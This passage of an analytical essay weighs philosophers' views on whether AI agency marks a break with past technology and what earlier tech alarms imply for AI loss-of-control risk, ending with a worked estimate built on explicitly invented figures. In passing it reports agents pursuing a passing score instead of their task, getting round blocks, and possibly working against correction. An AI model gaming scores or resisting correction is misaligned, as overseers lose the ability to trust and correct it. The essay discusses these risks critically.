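### Philosophers on each side

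In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, Tobias Rees argues that AI breaks with the way people have understood themselves and their machines. He regards the view that AI is just another tool as defensive. Defensiveness may explain why some people hold this view, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

A speech at an Oxford colloquium on AI in January 2026 calls AI an increasingly broad paradigm shift (University of Oxford, 2026). The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used this term for changes in science that can't be understood as a gradual continuation of existing methods. But such a shift does not require a machine that acts on its own, since the telescope helped overturn existing astronomy even though astronomers had to point it.

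Floridi's view that AI acts without understanding is a more specific reason to see a break. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for one of his lectures, calls AI "a radically new kind of agency". However, the homing torpedo was already acting successfully without understanding in 1943. Floridi's claim is more plausible if it is about the range of tasks AI can do, since AI can answer letters and write software, while the torpedo could only pursue a target.

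On the other side, *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the relation of control between people and AI has not changed since the first AI programs, because even a very capable AI needs somebody to activate it and give it an input, and that only a radically new architecture could change this. Somebody does have to start today's agents, at least at the beginning of a chain of events, but starting a process is different from controlling it. A hiker who starts an avalanche can't steer or stop it. The argument is a good reason to hold the person who activates an AI responsible, but it gives little reason to expect that she can stop what follows.

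Anoush Margaryan replies to Harari in the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool*. She says that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines can't currently do these things. An AI agent that seeks a refund to pay for a faster train seems to show some forethought, so her case is stronger on self-reflection.

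*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), by Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, offers the most developed argument against a break. Drawing on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, Fenoglio argues that a thing has agency in the relevant sense only if it takes part in a practice in which others can challenge it, demand reasons and hold it to its commitments. Language models, however capable, don't take part in this practice, so he describes what AI agents do as "unsupervised execution, not autonomy".

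Fenoglio sees a difference of kind between people and all machines, but not between old machines and new ones. He also concedes that an agent can follow paths its designers never anticipated, faster than anyone can supervise it. That concession is enough to support a worry about losing control. He says the models in the Hugging Face attack pursued the goal they had been given, but he was writing in July, before METR found evidence that many of them were pursuing a passing score instead.

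In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that machines cannot be placed on a scale of agency, because agency is a status that arises from social interaction and varies with the observer and the setting, not a measurable property of an individual. Like Bryson, they warn that calling models agents could shift blame away from companies. The five questions in the table partly avoid their objection, because a tester can find out whether a system gets round a block without deciding whether to call it an agent. But the answers still vary with the setting, since the same model can do much less without internet access.

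### Whether earlier false alarms count against this one

The first of three common inferences from history is that earlier alarms about runaway technology were mostly wrong, so people should discount the present one. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on the charge that people worried about AI are doomsday prophets, describes one version of this argument, that predictions of human extinction are generally dubious because none has ever come true. The essay treats this as a legitimate but weak argument from past experience. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and says that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there.

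A count of zero does not show that the risk is zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time, given that it has happened *s* times in *n* trials:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 20 false alarms and no disaster, the rule gives a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%. After 100, it gives about 1%. The rule assumes that every underlying rate was equally likely initially, which is debatable, but it shows how slowly a record without disasters should reassure anyone. Extinction is also a special case, because nobody would survive to record that a prediction of it had been correct.

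Alarms about smaller disasters don't have this problem, but they are difficult to score. Some were right, such as the warnings about lead in petrol and the fear that cars would change towns. But a warning that leads people to prevent the harm may later look like a false alarm. If governments had banned CFCs before they did noticeable damage, people might now think Molina and Rowland worried too much.

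A further reply is that most earlier warnings were about systems, while the present one is also about machines with goals. Butler's steam engines and Ellul's technique could not look for ways around people's efforts to stop them. If Butler was wrong about steam engines, we can infer little from that about a program that can look for such ways.

However, some earlier alarms were about machines with goals. Wiener raised one in 1960, and by 2026 agents were pursuing a score instead of their assigned task, though nothing like the nuclear war in his example had followed. His case suggests that such a warning can correctly describe how machines will go wrong but still be mistaken, or at least very early, about the harm.

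### Whether surviving uncontrolled technology is reassuring

Humanity's survival so far is less reassuring about losing control of AI than it sounds. Someone who agrees with Ellul could argue that technology was never under control and humanity survived anyway, so losing control of AI may not be so bad. It is doubtful that technology was never under control, since governments did redirect several of the technologies they seriously tried to control. Even if it were true, humanity may have survived by luck. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe had been 1% every year, humanity would still have had a 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, chance of getting through 80 years without one.

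Kulveit and colleagues give another reason not to rely on past survival: every earlier system still needed people to run it. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sums to do. Workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, even as employers introduced new machines. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence on human workers protects them because they "have never seen its absence".

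If they are right, the record is evidence only that humanity can survive uncontrolled systems that need its labour. It contains no complete example of a system that doesn't, though governments that rely on oil revenue come closer than most. The reply applies to a future in which AI can replace people across the economy. Today's agents still need people to steer them through longer tasks, so the protection that comes from needing human labour is largely in place.

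### Whether an unprecedented technology makes history irrelevant

The record of earlier technologies would bear even on a machine with wholly new abilities, because that machine would enter a world where firms still compete, regulators act late and officials ignore warnings. Knight's employees, for example, did not read their e-mail, and a better machine would not have changed that. People who stress AI's novelty often conclude that the record has no bearing on AI. Their position is hard to test unless they say which new feature matters and why, because they can dismiss any reassuring precedent by saying that future AI will be different.

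Jedlička argues that researchers can infer something about how people will deal with AI from how they have dealt with technology in the past. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He uses historical analogies to find recurring patterns and doesn't claim that AI will repeat any one precedent exactly.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* draws the more hopeful lesson that societies have historically absorbed sudden changes into new institutions. But they needed time. Half a century passed, for example, between the first warnings about leaded petrol and serious federal action in the United States. The lesson is not very reassuring if AI improves much faster than institutions can respond.

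History is thus a better guide to what people will do about AI than to what AI will do. The two are related, however, because a late response is less useful if the technology has become harder to correct in the meantime. Lead did not become harder to remove from petrol while the ban was delayed, but AI could become harder to correct during a similar delay.

### A worked example with invented figures

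Suppose a historian studies 20 technologies that people feared would escape control, and finds that three of them did. The base rate is 3/20, or 15%. Suppose also that if AI belongs in a different class, because it can pursue goals and work against correction, its chance of escaping control is 40%. All these figures are invented. If *c* is the historian's confidence that AI belongs with the 20, the overall risk is

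*r* = *c* × 0.15 + (1 − *c*) × 0.40

With 70% confidence, the risk is 10.5% + 12% = 22.5%. With 30% confidence, it is 4.5% + 28% = 32.5%. Two people who agree on every historical fact can therefore differ by ten percentage points in their risk estimates because they classify AI differently.

The result also depends heavily on the 40%:

| Risk if AI belongs to another class | Overall risk at 70% confidence | Overall risk at 30% confidence |
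|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 8% |
| 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 40% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| 80% | 34.5% | 60.5% |

In the first row, a person who is more convinced that AI is new should worry less, perhaps because an AI agent, unlike a car-dependent city, can follow an instruction to stop. In the second row, how AI is classified makes no difference. Novelty is alarming only if there is a separate reason to think the new class is more dangerous than the old one.

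The historian's 20 cases can't provide that reason, because they all belong to the old class. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that existential risk from AI has no reference class. The 40% would have to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on whether agents accept correction or arguments about what happens when institutions no longer need people. Experiments can make the figure less arbitrary, but they test today's agents, and the worry is mostly about later ones.

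The 15% is itself uncertain, because historians disagree about what counts as escape. Only one of the 20 cases might qualify under a stricter definition, and six under a more lenient one. If the 70% confidence and the 40% stay the same, the overall risk would be 15.5% or 33%, respectively.

The formula also assumes that AI belongs to one class or the other. An AI industry that no government can slow down could be deploying agents that no company can correct, which is the case of both kinds of autonomy at once. Suppose the 15% covers only the danger from the industry and the 40% only the danger from the agents' own goals. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is

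1 − 0.85 × 0.60 = 49%

This is higher than either figure alone, so averaging the two classes could seriously understate the risk.

Real estimates vary even more than these invented ones. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried different ways of choosing and combining reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The resulting starting estimates of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%, a factor of twelve. The estimates of loss of control therefore varied much less than those of extinction, and one is a poor substitute for the other.
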